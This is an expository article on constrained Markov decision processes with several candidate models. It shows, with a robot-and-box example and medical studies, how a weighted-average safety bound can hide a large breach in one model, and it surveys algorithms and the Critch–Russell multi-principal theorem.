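# Safety bounds that hold on average across models but fail in one of them

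## Several models, one policy and one safety bound

A safety bound is an upper limit on the harm that an automated agent may cause. An operator might require that a warehouse robot injure someone in at most one shift in a million. To check a plan against this limit, the operator needs a model, which describes how the world responds to the agent's actions and how much harm results. Often there are several models and nobody can settle which is right, but the agent can follow only one plan. A common approach is to give each model a weight and require that the weighted average of the harm stay under the limit. A plan can pass that test and still far exceed the limit in one of the models, which may be the one that a person working beside the agent believes.

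Work on this problem comes from operations research, reinforcement learning (in which agents learn by trial and error) and research on robots that share a workspace with people, all of which start from the same mathematical object.

### Markov decision processes and cost bounds

A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes a decision-maker who acts repeatedly in an uncertain world. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by five parts: a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each move from one state to another under a given action, the transition probabilities of those moves, and a distribution over starting states. At each step, the agent in state s takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), and collects the reward for that move. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend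 only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The most general policies can depend on the whole history and choose actions at random. The simplest always choose the same action in the same state. Grand-Clément is wary of random choice in practice because a hospital would have trouble explaining to its doctors why a random number generator had picked the treatment.

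The return of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. In symbols, the return of policy π under transition probabilities P is

R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the expectation over chance events, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. The formula has two arguments, π and P. The same policy can have a high return under one set of transition probabilities and a low one under another.

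If harm counts only as a deduction from reward, a large enough gain elsewhere outweighs it. A constrained Markov decision process avoids this by measuring harm separately from reward. As *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes, the designer adds one or more cost functions, each with its own threshold, and looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total costs all stay within their thresholds. With a single cost, the problem is to maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, where J is the return, C the expected total cost and d the bound. The policies that satisfy the constraint form the feasible set. The survey assumes that this set is not empty, which matters because a strict enough bound can rule out every policy.

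The bound's meaning depends on the cost function. Suppose the cost is 1 when the agent enters a failure state and 0 otherwise. If failure ends the run and there is no discounting, the expected total cost is the probability of failure, so C(π) ≤ 0.05 allows at most a 5% chance of it. The survey's examples include a spacecraft crashing on landing, a legged robot falling over, a patient dying in intensive care and a blackout on a power grid. In each case the bound limits a harm probability, the chance that the policy leads to the outcome the designer wants to prevent.

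An ordinary finite MDP always has a best policy that takes a fixed action in each state. With constraints, the best policy may have to randomise, as the survey reports from Eitan Altman's work. For example, if a fast route breaks the bound and a slow route leaves room to spare, a policy that chooses between them at random, with the right probabilities, can use exactly the risk that the bound allows and earn more reward than the slow route alone.

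Many algorithms find such policies by maximising reward minus λ times cost, where λ is an adjustable weight. They raise λ while the policy's cost exceeds the bound and lower it when the cost is below the bound. A high final λ means the agent had to give up a lot of reward to bring the cost down.

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy can keep the expected total cost of a run within budget and still take isolated unsafe actions. That expectation is an average over the chance events inside a single model, whose probabilities are assumed to be correct.

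*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the aim of a safe learner in the usual form, the highest expected return with expected cost below d, and adds that both quantities refer to the true dynamics of the world, which the learner does not know. Nobody can therefore directly evaluate the constraint the designer cares about. The designer can only evaluate a policy's cost in a particular model.

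### Candidate models and their weights

A candidate model is a complete description of how the world responds to actions and what they cost. It might be right, or someone who matters might hold it. Uncertainty about which candidate is right differs from the randomness within each one, as a small example from Grand-Clément shows. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise. The other action reverses these probabilities. Only the good state gives a reward, so the first action is always correct if p is 1 and always wrong if p is 0. Someone who does not know p has at least two candidate models with opposite best actions, and planning more carefully within either one will not reveal which model to use.

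Conflicting data are one reason to have several candidate models. In medicine, for example, two well-established calculators, one from the American heart associations and one from the Framingham Heart Study, give different estimates of a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke, and the best time to start medication depends on which one the doctor uses. *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes*, by Steimle, Kaufman and Denton, addresses this case with an MDP that has several sets of rewards and transition probabilities, and looks for a single policy with the best weighted performance over all of them. *Optimal healthcare decision making under multiple mathematical models* addresses the same difficulty in prostate cancer screening, where researchers have built more than one model of the disease and these can lead to conflicting decisions.

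Experts can also disagree about a model when no data set is involved. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a plan to preserve an endangered bird species, where several specialists dispute parts of the model. (A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent has only partial information about the current state.) The framework uses a finite set of models that share the same states, actions and observations but may differ in their transition probabilities, rewards and how observations arise. The same model applies throughout a run.

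Bovy and colleagues also warn that if one expert's model has much larger rewards than the others, a policy meant to be robust across all the experts may favor that model just because its numbers are larger. The experts need to calibrate their rewards first. Harm probabilities don't have this problem, since they all lie between 0 and 1, but the experts must still agree on what counts as harm.

The models can also represent different scenarios in which a system might have to operate, with no dispute involved, as in *Computation of weighted sums of rewards for concurrent MDPs*. The task is again to find a single policy that does well in each.

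A planner can average over candidate models by giving each one a non-negative weight, with the weights summing to one. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) defines a policy's return as the weighted mean of its returns across the models. For n models with weights w₁ to wₙ, in which the policy has returns R₁ to Rₙ, the planner maximises w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ. The weights can express degrees of belief, but the formula works equally well with weights chosen for other reasons. Bovy and colleagues use no weights, because they do not want to prefer one expert over another.

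### Explicable planning and the human's model

The remaining source of candidates is a person who works with the agent and pictures the task differently. This case has its own literature on explicable planning, in which the agent plans to act as the person expects.

Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, introduced the idea with a robot that has to darken a room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. Breaking the bulbs may be the cheapest plan in the robot's own model, for example because the robot has trouble moving around, which the people in the room may not know. To them the plan makes no sense. Earlier work on robots among people had concentrated on modelling the human: what the person can do and what the person intends. Zhang and colleagues went one level deeper, to the human's model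 of the robot. They placed it beside the robot's own model and asked for a plan π that minimises

cost(π) + α · dist(π, π′),

where π′ is the plan the human anticipates, dist measures how far apart two plans are, and α sets the relative weight of the two concerns. The hard part is π′, since the human's model is hidden and may differ from the robot's in any respect. Zhang and colleagues therefore learned a stand-in for the distance from examples in which people labelled a robot's actions with the task each seemed to serve. In the version they used for evaluation, the explicability of a plan is the share of its actions to which a person can attach some task.

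A robot that knows of such a mismatch can also explain itself. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a choice between conforming to human expectations and changing them through explanation. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) combines the two, partly because a human who does not know of some safety constraint may expect a plan that is too costly in the robot's model. Explaining also takes resources such as bandwidth, which may be very limited for a robot in a collapsed building.

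Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2024), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, added a safety bound to this setting. They use two MDPs with the same states and actions. The agent's model contains the true transition probabilities and the reward function its engineers wrote. The human's model contains what the human believes about both, and about the discount factor. They assume that the agent has access to both models and that the human expects the behaviour with the highest return in the human's model, so the agent acts explicably by earning a high return there. The agent maximises that return while keeping its return in its own model, from every state, to at least a fraction δ of the best possible. If δ is 0.9 and returns are positive, the agent may give up at most a tenth of what it could earn in its own model to meet the human's expectations. Safety here means a minimum return in the agent's model,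 on the assumption that unsafe behaviour earns little.

Hanni and colleagues object to weighted sums in two places. The first is their discussion of earlier explicable planning, where a single factor, like α above, sets the trade-off between cost and explicability. The two quantities have different scales and nothing limits the loss in the agent's model, so a planner can increase explicability by behaving unsafely. The second is their discussion of methods that solve several MDPs at once by maximising a combined or weighted sum, for which they cite Singh and Cohn (1997) and Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch (2019). They write that such methods can produce policies that "breach safety bounds or exhibit poor quality in the human's model" because the methods do not account explicitly for safety constraints.

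The wording names two separate faults. In the paper's formulation, the safety bound applies to the agent's model, which is treated as the truth, and "poor quality" in the human's model means a low return there. The paper does not discuss a policy that breaks a safety bound in the human's model. The same failure arises in that case, however, because a weighted sum yields one total, and good figures in some terms can make up for a bad figure in any other, whichever model it comes from. It also makes sense to place a bound on the human's model because the person may have noticed something the robot's sensors missed.

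### A robot, a box and three places to put it

Hanni and colleagues illustrate their problem with a robot arm that hands a box to a person. It can set the box down at A, close to the person, or at B. The robot might tip over a cup near A. If the cup is empty, the risk is negligible and the robot should use A, as the person expects. If it contains water, a spill could lead to an electric shock and the robot should use B. In their example, the robot's model includes the water, but the person cannot tell whether the cup is full.

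The running example is an invented adaptation of that scene. It gives the knowledge of the water to the human and adds a third location and further models. The robot may put the box at A, B or C, with returns of 10, 8 and 6, and these returns are the same in every model, so that the models disagree only about harm. Three candidate models are in play:

- In model 1 nothing is wrong. It has a weight of 0.60.
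- In model 2 the stand at B is loose. It has a weight of 0.35.
- In the human's model the cup at A is full and stands next to electrical wiring. It has a weight of 0.05.

The robot places the box once, so a policy is a choice of location and discounting doesn't matter. An accident has cost 1 and any other outcome has cost 0, so the expected cost in each model is the harm probability. The safety bound d is 0.05.

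| Location | Return in every model | Harm probability in model 1 (weight 0.60) | Harm probability in model 2 (weight 0.35) | Harm probability in the human's model (weight 0.05) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| B | 8 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| C | 6 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Each harm probability is conditional on its model. The 0.08 in the row for B, for example, is the chance of an accident if the robot puts the box there and model 2 correctly describes the room.

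## How a weighted average hides a breach in one model

Location A earns the highest return, 10, and carries by far the highest risk in the human's model, 0.60. The averaged constraint admits it all the same. The weighted average of its three harm probabilities is

0.60 × 0.01 + 0.35 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.006 + 0.007 + 0.030 = 0.043,

which is under the bound of 0.05. Location B averages 0.0355 and C averages 0.0115, so all three pass, and a robot that maximises return puts the box at A. If the person is right about the cup and the wiring, the robot has accepted a chance of an accident twelve times the bound.

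The human's model supplies more than two thirds of the 0.043, even though its weight of 0.05 reduces its harm probability of 0.60 to 0.030. Models 1 and 2 contribute 0.013, which leaves 0.037 of the allowance for the human's model. Dividing 0.037 by the weight of 0.05 gives 0.74, so the chance of an accident in the human's model could rise to 0.74 before A failed the test.

An operator might respond by giving the human's model more weight. If models 1 and 2 keep their ratio of 60 to 35, their average harm at A is about 0.0137. If the human's model has weight w, the overall average is 0.60w + 0.0137(1 − w), which exceeds 0.05 once w is above about 6.2%. A weight of 7% would have blocked A, so the bound seems to have only narrowly failed to block it.

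The 6.2% figure depends on A's harm probability in the human's model. If that probability were 0.30 and everything else stayed the same, blocking A would require a weight of about 12.7%. At 0.06, just over the bound, it would require about 78%. The required weight approaches 1 as the breach shrinks, so no weight below 1 catches every breach.

### What the average guarantees

Suppose there are n candidate models with weights w₁ to wₙ, and a policy has expected costs h₁ to hₙ in them, none of which is negative. In the example these costs are the harm probabilities. The averaged constraint is

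w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ ≤ d.

Now drop every term on the left except the one for model j. The dropped terms are all zero or more, so the remaining term cannot exceed the original sum. Hence wⱼhⱼ ≤ d, and if wⱼ is positive,

hⱼ ≤ d / wⱼ.

The averaged constraint guarantees only that the cost in model j is at most d/wⱼ. A policy can reach that limit, if a cost of that size is possible, by having zero cost in every other model. With d at 0.05, the limits are about 0.083 in model 1, 0.143 in model 2 and 1 in the human's model. The cost is a probability, so a limit of 1 rules nothing out. If a model's weight is no larger than d, a policy can satisfy the averaged constraint and still be certain to cause harm in that model.

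A stricter bound lowers the permitted harm, but one model's harm probability can still exceed the bound by the same factor. With a bound of one in a million, a model of weight 0.05 may still have a harm probability of one in 50,000, twenty times the bound. The problem can arise even if nobody has dismissed any model as unlikely. If twenty experts each supply a model and the models are weighted equally, each has a weight of 0.05. Under a bound of 0.05, a policy can pass even though disaster is certain under one expert's model, as long as it is impossible under the other nineteen.

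The rule is a case of Markov's inequality, which says that if a random quantity is never negative, the probability that it reaches some positive level a is at most its mean divided by a. If we draw a model at random, with the weights as probabilities, its harm probability is a random quantity with a mean of at most d. Models with a harm probability of a or more therefore have a total weight of at most d/a. That total includes the weight wⱼ of any single model j with harm probability a, so wⱼ ≤ d/a, which rearranges to the rule above. If d is 0.05, for example, models with a harm probability of 0.5 or more can have at most a tenth of the weight.

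For levels at or below d, Markov's inequality gives a limit of 1 or more, which rules nothing out. The averaged constraint therefore hardly restricts the total weight of models that break the bound by a little. Suppose d is 0.05, and harm is 0.0505 in models with a total weight of 0.99 and zero in the rest. The average is 0.049995, so the policy passes, although it breaches the bound in models that carry 99% of the weight.

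### When gains can offset losses

This argument assumes that costs are never negative. If a good result in one model can count as a negative cost, dropping the other terms is no longer valid, because some of them may be negative and lower the sum.

A bound on weighted average return can hold even when the return in one model is very low. Suppose the operator requires a weighted average return of at least 5, and a policy gets a return of 10 in the models that make up 0.95 of the weight. Those models contribute 9.5 to the average, so the return in the human's model, which has a weight of 0.05, can fall to −90. If the policy gets 20 in the other models, the return in the human's model can fall to −280. If no model can yield a return above a known maximum G, a required average of f guarantees a return of at least (f − (1 − wⱼ)G) / wⱼ in model j, where wⱼ is that model's weight. As the example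 shows, this guarantee is weak when the weight is small. Hanni and colleagues define safety as a minimum return, so averaging their requirement over several models would give only this weaker guarantee for each model.

An example from medicine uses real data and gives neither model a small weight. Steimle (2019), in *Stochastic Dynamic Optimization Under Ambiguity*, computed policies for starting blood pressure and cholesterol drugs in people with type 2 diabetes. The two models were the heart associations' risk calculator and the Framingham risk calculator. The study measured outcomes in quality-adjusted life years, which count years of life and deduct for side effects.

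For women, the policy that is best in the Framingham model gains 1,670.4 of these years per 1,000 patients in that model, compared with never starting treatment. In the heart associations' model, the same policy loses 155.3, which makes it worse than no treatment. Steimle suggests that it puts many women on medication whose side effects outweigh the small reduction in risk that this model predicts. With equal weights, the policy gains 757.5 on average, so it would easily satisfy a rule that treatment must on average be no worse than no treatment. A compromise policy in the same study gains 147.9 and 1,464.1 in the two models, an average of 806.0. The average for the policy that harms patients in one model is therefore only about 6% lower than for one that helps them in both.

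### Tightening the average

Because harm in model j can reach d/wⱼ, one fix is to lower the limit on the average from d to d × w_min, where w_min is the smallest weight. If costs are non-negative, the derivation above then gives hⱼ ≤ d × w_min / wⱼ. This is at most d because no weight is smaller than w_min, so any policy that meets the lower limit satisfies the bound in every model.

In the example, the new limit on the average is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Even location C, which has the lowest average at 0.0115, exceeds it, so the robot has nowhere to put the box. Yet C satisfies the original bound in all three models, with harm probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04. A location with the same harm probability in every model would pass only if that probability were 0.0025 or less, a twentieth of the operator's original bound. The limit also depends on the weight of the least credible model. If someone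 adds a model with a weight of 0.001, the permitted average drops to 0.00005 for every policy, including those that are harmless in the new model.

Without further information, no looser limit would be sound. A policy with harm just above d in the model with the smallest weight, and zero elsewhere, averages just above d × w_min, so any higher limit would miss some such policy. An operator who knows that every harm probability is at least 0.01, as in the example, can raise the limit to 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.012 and still catch every breach. C then correctly passes, and A and B fail. But the operator had to look at the harm in each model to find that minimum, and anyone with those figures can compare each of them with d directly.

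### Averaging results and averaging parameters

So far the averaging has come last. The planner works out the harm probability of the policy in each model and then averages the results. A planner can also average the models' parameters first, to make a single blended model, and work out the harm there. The blended transition probabilities are

p̄(s′ | s, a) = w₁p₁(s′ | s, a) + … + wₙpₙ(s′ | s, a),

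with costs and rewards blended in the same way. This is cheaper, because the blended model is an ordinary MDP, and it can give a very different answer.

Suppose harm occurs only if two locks fail, one after the other. In one model both locks always fail, and in the other neither ever does. The models have equal weights, so averaging their harm probabilities gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. In the blended model, each lock fails independently with probability 0.5, so the probability of harm is 0.25.

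In the candidate models, the two locks share a common cause of failure, so if the first has failed, the second will too. The blended model keeps each lock's average failure rate but loses this connection, as if a model were drawn at random again at every step. With five locks, the blended model gives a harm probability of about 0.031, which satisfies a bound of 0.05, while the average of the harm probabilities from the separate models is still 0.5. Accidents that happen only when several safeguards fail together have this structure, so a policy can meet the bound in the blended model and still fail even the averaged constraint.

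The blended model can also overstate the risk. If harm follows when at least one of two locks fails, the average of the candidate models' results remains 0.5, but the blended model gives 0.75. If harm follows only when exactly one lock fails, both candidate models give zero, but the blended model gives 0.5.

In practical models, a single unknown often determines many transition probabilities. Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch, in *Computation of weighted sums of rewards for concurrent MDPs*, give the example of a queue's service rate, which appears in many entries of the transition matrix and must have the same value in all of them.

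Both ways of averaging give the same result when only one uncertain step matters, as with the box, which the robot places once. They also give the same result when the models have the same transition probabilities and differ only in rewards or costs. Grand-Clément shows this for returns, where it holds because expected reward is a linear function of the rewards. People who agree on what will happen and disagree only about how bad it would be can therefore blend their cost functions and get the correct average, but that average can still hide a breach in one of the models.

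Steimle calls planning in the blended model the mean value problem, and in the thesis tested it on random problems of varying size, starting from four states, four actions, four models and four decision times. The resulting policies had a weighted return 3.5% below the best on average and 51.9% below in the worst case. In *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (2021), Steimle found that blending can be nearly optimal when the models are similar, and that its disadvantage tends to grow with the variance among their parameters. These comparisons measure only return. A policy can come close to the best weighted return and still appear safe only because the blended model treats linked failures as independent.

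### Choosing a policy by its weighted return

Many planners who use several models set no separate safety bound and look for the policy with the highest weighted return, w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ. Steimle, Kaufman and Denton developed this approach at about the same time as Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch, and the thesis calls it the weighted value problem. Harm affects the choice of policy only to the extent that it reduces reward.

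In the box example, suppose an accident reduces the robot's reward by 50. Location A then has a weighted return of 10 − 50 × 0.043 = 7.85, compared with 6.225 for B and 5.425 for C. In the human's model, A is worth −20, B 6.5 and C 4. C overtakes A in weighted return only if the deduction for an accident exceeds about 127. B is the best choice in the human's model when the deduction is 50, but it never has the highest weighted return at any deduction.

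This example is easy to solve because the robot acts only once. For longer tasks, planners usually use dynamic programming, which starts at the final step, finds the best action in each state there, and works backwards. In a single MDP, the planner needs only the value of each possible next state at each stage, because the best action in a state does not depend on how the agent got there.

When several models have different transition probabilities, the best action in a state depends on the agent's earlier actions. If a state is easy to reach in one model and hard to reach in another, an agent that reaches it learns something about which model is correct, and the same action may be good in one model and useless in the other. How much the agent learns depends on its earlier actions, which a planner working backwards has not yet chosen.

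Steimle gives an example with two models weighted 0.8 and 0.2. The agent earns a reward of 1 if it leaves a junction by the correct exit. In the heavier model, it reaches the junction with probability 0.1 whatever it does at the start. In the lighter model, that probability is 0.9 if it starts with action 1 and 0.1 if it starts with action 2. At the junction, action 2 is correct in the heavier model and action 1 is correct in the lighter one.

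A planner working backwards with the original weights compares 0.8 with 0.2 and chooses action 2 at the junction. That policy earns 0.1 in the heavier model and nothing in the lighter one, a weighted return of 0.08. Taking action 1 both times earns nothing in the heavier model and 0.9 in the lighter one, a weighted return of 0.18. Action 1 is better at the junction because an agent that has taken action 1 and reached it is in the lighter model with a probability of about 69%. The policy with the best weighted return therefore earns nothing in the model that has four fifths of the weight, so even a large weight on a model does not guarantee a good return in it.

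An agent that remembers its history can sometimes avoid such sacrifices. In another of Steimle's examples, the agent passes through a different state in each model before reaching the same decision, where the correct action depends on the model. If it remembers its route, it earns 1 in both models. If its policy can depend only on the current state, and the models have weights of 0.95 and 0.05, it does best on average by taking the action that suits the model with the larger weight, earning 1 in that model and 0 in the other. Steimle nevertheless concentrates on policies without memory, because they are easier for doctors to turn into treatment guidelines.

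### How hard the problem is, and how planners solve it

The weighted value problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. *Policy Based Branch and Bound* (Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton, 2021) cites separate proofs for tasks with a fixed number of steps and tasks that go on indefinitely.

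The proof in Steimle's thesis, of a result first obtained by Le Tallec, turns a standard logic puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause in a set holds, where each clause is a condition such as "u₁ is true or u₂ is false or u₃ is true". The planning problem has one state for each variable, in which the agent chooses true or false, and one model for each clause. In each model, the agent moves through the variables and avoids a cost of 1 by making a choice that satisfies that model's clause. A policy has a weighted cost of zero exactly when it satisfies every clause, so anyone who could quickly find such policies could quickly solve the puzzle. The argument works for any positive weights, because the difficulty lies in finding one policy that suits all the models.

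This construction needs one model per clause, but Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch show that two models are enough to make the problem hard for tasks without a fixed end. Grand-Clément notes that it remains hard with two equally weighted models even when the agent may use its whole history. For tasks of fixed length where the agent may use its history, Steimle's thesis places the problem in a class thought to be harder still. On problems with just two states, two actions, two models and five decision times, an exact method took 89 seconds on average and over 19 minutes at worst.

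Exact methods for policies without memory include mixed-integer programming, which uses yes-or-no variables to force the same action in every model, and branch and bound. Branch and bound first finds the best policy for each model separately, which is easy to compute. The weighted sum of those policies' returns is an upper limit on what any single policy can achieve. The algorithm then requires the policies to agree in one state after another, and abandons any line of search whose upper limit falls below the return of the best common policy found so far. In Steimle's tests, a version designed for this problem was much faster than an exact method based on the mixed-integer program.

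One approximation for larger problems is the backward method from the junction example, which Steimle calls Weight-Select-Update. In each state, it weights the models' values by the original weights, selects the action with the highest total, and updates the value of that action separately in each model. Despite its flaw, the method came within 1% of the best weighted return in all of Steimle's random tests of solution quality.

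In *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, Su and Petrik correct the flaw by recalculating the weights. Their algorithm starts from an existing policy and computes, for each state and time, the joint probability that a given model is correct and that the agent is in that state. It uses these probabilities as weights in a new backward pass, which produces a new policy, and repeats the process until the return, which never falls between rounds, stops rising. The algorithm can still miss the best policy, because sometimes the return improves only if the policy changes in two states at once.

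In a pest control problem with 100 models for planning and 100 others for testing, Su and Petrik's algorithm had a mean return of −1,067, against −1,915 for Weight-Select-Update and −2,147 for the blended model. The returns in this problem had a standard deviation of 1,986, so they varied widely around even the best mean. Su and Petrik's algorithm took 5.39 minutes, compared with 0.95 and 0.36 for the other two methods. On three other problems, concerning HIV treatment, inventory and a simulated river, the three methods performed almost equally.

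Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch compare five algorithms of three types: integer programming, general non-linear programming, and local search designed for the problem. The general non-linear methods often did worst and had trouble converging, while local search was much more efficient. Better algorithms of any type get closer to the highest weighted return, but they don't help when reaching it requires a poor result in one model.

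### Why the existence of good weights does not help to find them

A theorem by Grand-Clément seems to support the hope that well-chosen weights can produce a safe policy. Grand-Clément proves that any policy with the highest weighted return, for any non-negative weights that sum to one, is weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy has a strictly higher return in every model. If another policy did, its weighted return would be higher too.

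The converse also holds when policies may depend on history and use randomness. Every weakly Pareto-optimal policy then has the highest weighted return under some choice of weights. The proof represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are its returns in the different models. An agent can choose between two policies at random at the start, which averages their returns in every model at once. The set of points therefore contains the line segment between any two of its points, which makes it convex. The region of points that are better than a given weakly Pareto-optimal policy in every model is also convex, and no policy reaches it, so a flat surface can separate the two sets. The tilt of this surface gives the weights.

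So if a safe policy is also weakly Pareto-optimal, some choice of weights recovers it. But the proof derives those weights from the policy, so a planner who does not yet have the policy cannot use the proof to find them.

In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent chooses repeatedly between two actions, with a discount factor of ½. In model X, action 1 earns 1 and ends the task, while action 2 only wastes a step. In model Y, action 2 earns 4 and ends the task, while action 1 only wastes a step. Trying action 1 first and then action 2 earns 1 in X and 2 in Y. The opposite order earns ½ in X and 4 in Y.

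Suppose that safety requires a return of at least 0.7 in X and 2.8 in Y. Each order fails one of these requirements. A mixed policy that chooses the order by a fair coin toss at the start earns 0.75 in X and 3 in Y, which meets both. When the weight on X is above 0.8, trying action 1 first gives the highest weighted return but falls short in Y. When the weight is below 0.8, every policy with the highest weighted return earns 4 in Y but at most ½ in X, which falls short there. At exactly 0.8, both orders and every random mixture of them have the same weighted return of 1.2. As the theorem says, some weights make the safe mixture optimal, but those weights make the two unsafe orders equally optimal, so the weighted return alone gives no basis for choosing the mixture.

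Weak Pareto optimality is also a low standard for safety. In the same example, always taking action 2 earns nothing in X, but it is weakly Pareto-optimal because it earns 4 in Y and no policy can earn more there. It also maximizes the weighted average when Y has a weight of 1.

If the agent's policy can depend only on the current state, the set of achievable returns may not be convex, and the proof that suitable weights exist no longer applies. Randomness can matter more in that case. With weights of 0.8 on X and 0.2 on Y, always taking the same action gives a weighted return of 0.8, whichever action it is. Tossing a fair coin at every step raises this to about 1.07, but an agent that remembers what it has tried can get 1.2.

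A planner can look for suitable weights by trial and error, raising the weight of any model in which the current policy does badly. Steimle proves that, with two models, raising one model's weight never lowers the return in that model of the policy that Weight-Select-Update produces. The proof does not show how much the return will change, so the planner has to check the new policy in each model after every adjustment. Weights chosen this way no longer express how likely each model is, because the planner adjusts them until the policy passes the check in every model.

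## Where the weights come from and what a low one means

Planners usually fix the weights before they compare any policies. In *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, Su and Petrik list three ways to set them: ask experts, infer them from data by Bayes' rule, or treat every model as equally likely. They note that earlier work either assumed the decision-maker's estimates were accurate or used uniform weights. Few experts could justify giving the human's model a weight of 5% rather than 7%, yet in the box example that difference determines whether the robot may use location A.

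Equal weights depend on how someone has divided up the possibilities, so they aren't neutral. If an engineer splits model 1 into ten nearly identical variants, the weight on the human's model drops from 1/3 to 1/12, even though nobody has learned anything about the cup.

Bayes' rule updates the weights as evidence arrives. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) describes a learner that samples several candidate models and reweights them after each observation. It multiplies each model's weight by the observation's probability under that model, divided by the observation's probability under the learner's overall beliefs. The learner doesn't rescale the weights, so their total usually falls as the sampled models turn out to be unlikely. A low total is a sign that the learner should draw new models. An averaged constraint needs weights that sum to one, and rescaling them removes that sign.

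Li and Denton (2023), in *Multi-model Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, update weights in this way for men whose doctors monitor a prostate cancer before deciding whether to treat it. Four large studies of such patients gave significantly different estimates of how the disease progresses and how often a biopsy misses it. Updating favours models under which the observed results were more likely, even if none of the candidates is true, so a high weight shows only that a model has predicted better than the other candidates.

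Li and Denton interpret a weight as "the importance and/or the probability of being the true model". Importance and probability can differ. Test results can help show whether a model is true, but they can't show how much its holder's interests should count.

Importance matters most when the weights come from bargaining among the people an agent serves. The planner then weights their utilities, the numbers that express how much each person values each outcome. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), such weights correspond to each person's bargaining power or relative importance. If the people hold different beliefs, they can all expect to do better under an agreement that lets the weights change after signing than under one that keeps them fixed.

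### The theorem of Critch and Russell

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider an agent that acts for two principals, the people or organisations it serves. Each principal describes the task with a separate POMDP. The two POMDPs share the same actions, possible observations and number of steps, but may differ in how the world responds to actions, what the agent will observe, and the utility of each course of events. The agent remembers its whole history and can choose at random between policies at the start. The principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account.

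The two principals want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no change could make it better for one without making it worse for the other, with each judging by their own beliefs. John Harsanyi showed that when the principals share beliefs, such a policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch and Russell show that this result does not hold when the principals' beliefs differ.

In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. If the robot always halves the cake, both get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement. A robot that waits to see the cake and then maximises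 a fixed weighted sum of their values can't do this. If the weight on Alice is between one third and two thirds, it halves every cake. If the weight is outside that range, it gives every cake to the same person. At exactly one third or two thirds, two of the choices tie, but no way of breaking the tie gives both of them an expected 27.

For the general case, let w¹ and w² be starting weights, and let Pʲ(o | do(a)) be the probability that principal j's model gives to everything observed so far, given the actions taken. The "do" means that the agent's own choices do not count as evidence for either model. The theorem states that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some starting weights, the agent acts at every step so as to maximise

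w¹ · P¹(o | do(a)) · E¹[U¹] + w² · P²(o | do(a)) · E²[U²],

where Eʲ[Uʲ] is the utility that principal j would expect from the action, given the history so far and the agent's later policy. The agent therefore evaluates each person's utility with that person's own beliefs, and multiplies each starting weight by how well that person predicted the observations.

The first of the proof's three steps shows that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises w¹E¹[U¹] + w²E²[U²] for some weights w¹ and w², with both expectations taken at the start. This follows from the convexity argument that Grand-Clément uses for weighted returns.

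Next, Critch and Russell treat this sum as the expected utility in a single invented problem. Before the first step, a coin toss picks Alice with probability w¹ or Bob with probability w². The world then follows that person's model, and only that person's utility counts. The agent never sees the result of the toss.

The best policy in a single problem takes the best action at each point given the history. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin favoured principal j is proportional to wʲ · Pʲ(o | do(a)), which gives the formula above. If both principals give every observation the same probability, the factors cancel and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's result. In the cake example, equal starting weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob when the robot sees red. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 27, and splitting it in half is worth 20.

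The equivalence can fail if one principal has a weight of zero, because a policy that maximises the sum may then be only weakly Pareto-optimal. An earlier version, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), avoids this problem by defining Pareto optimality in the weak sense.

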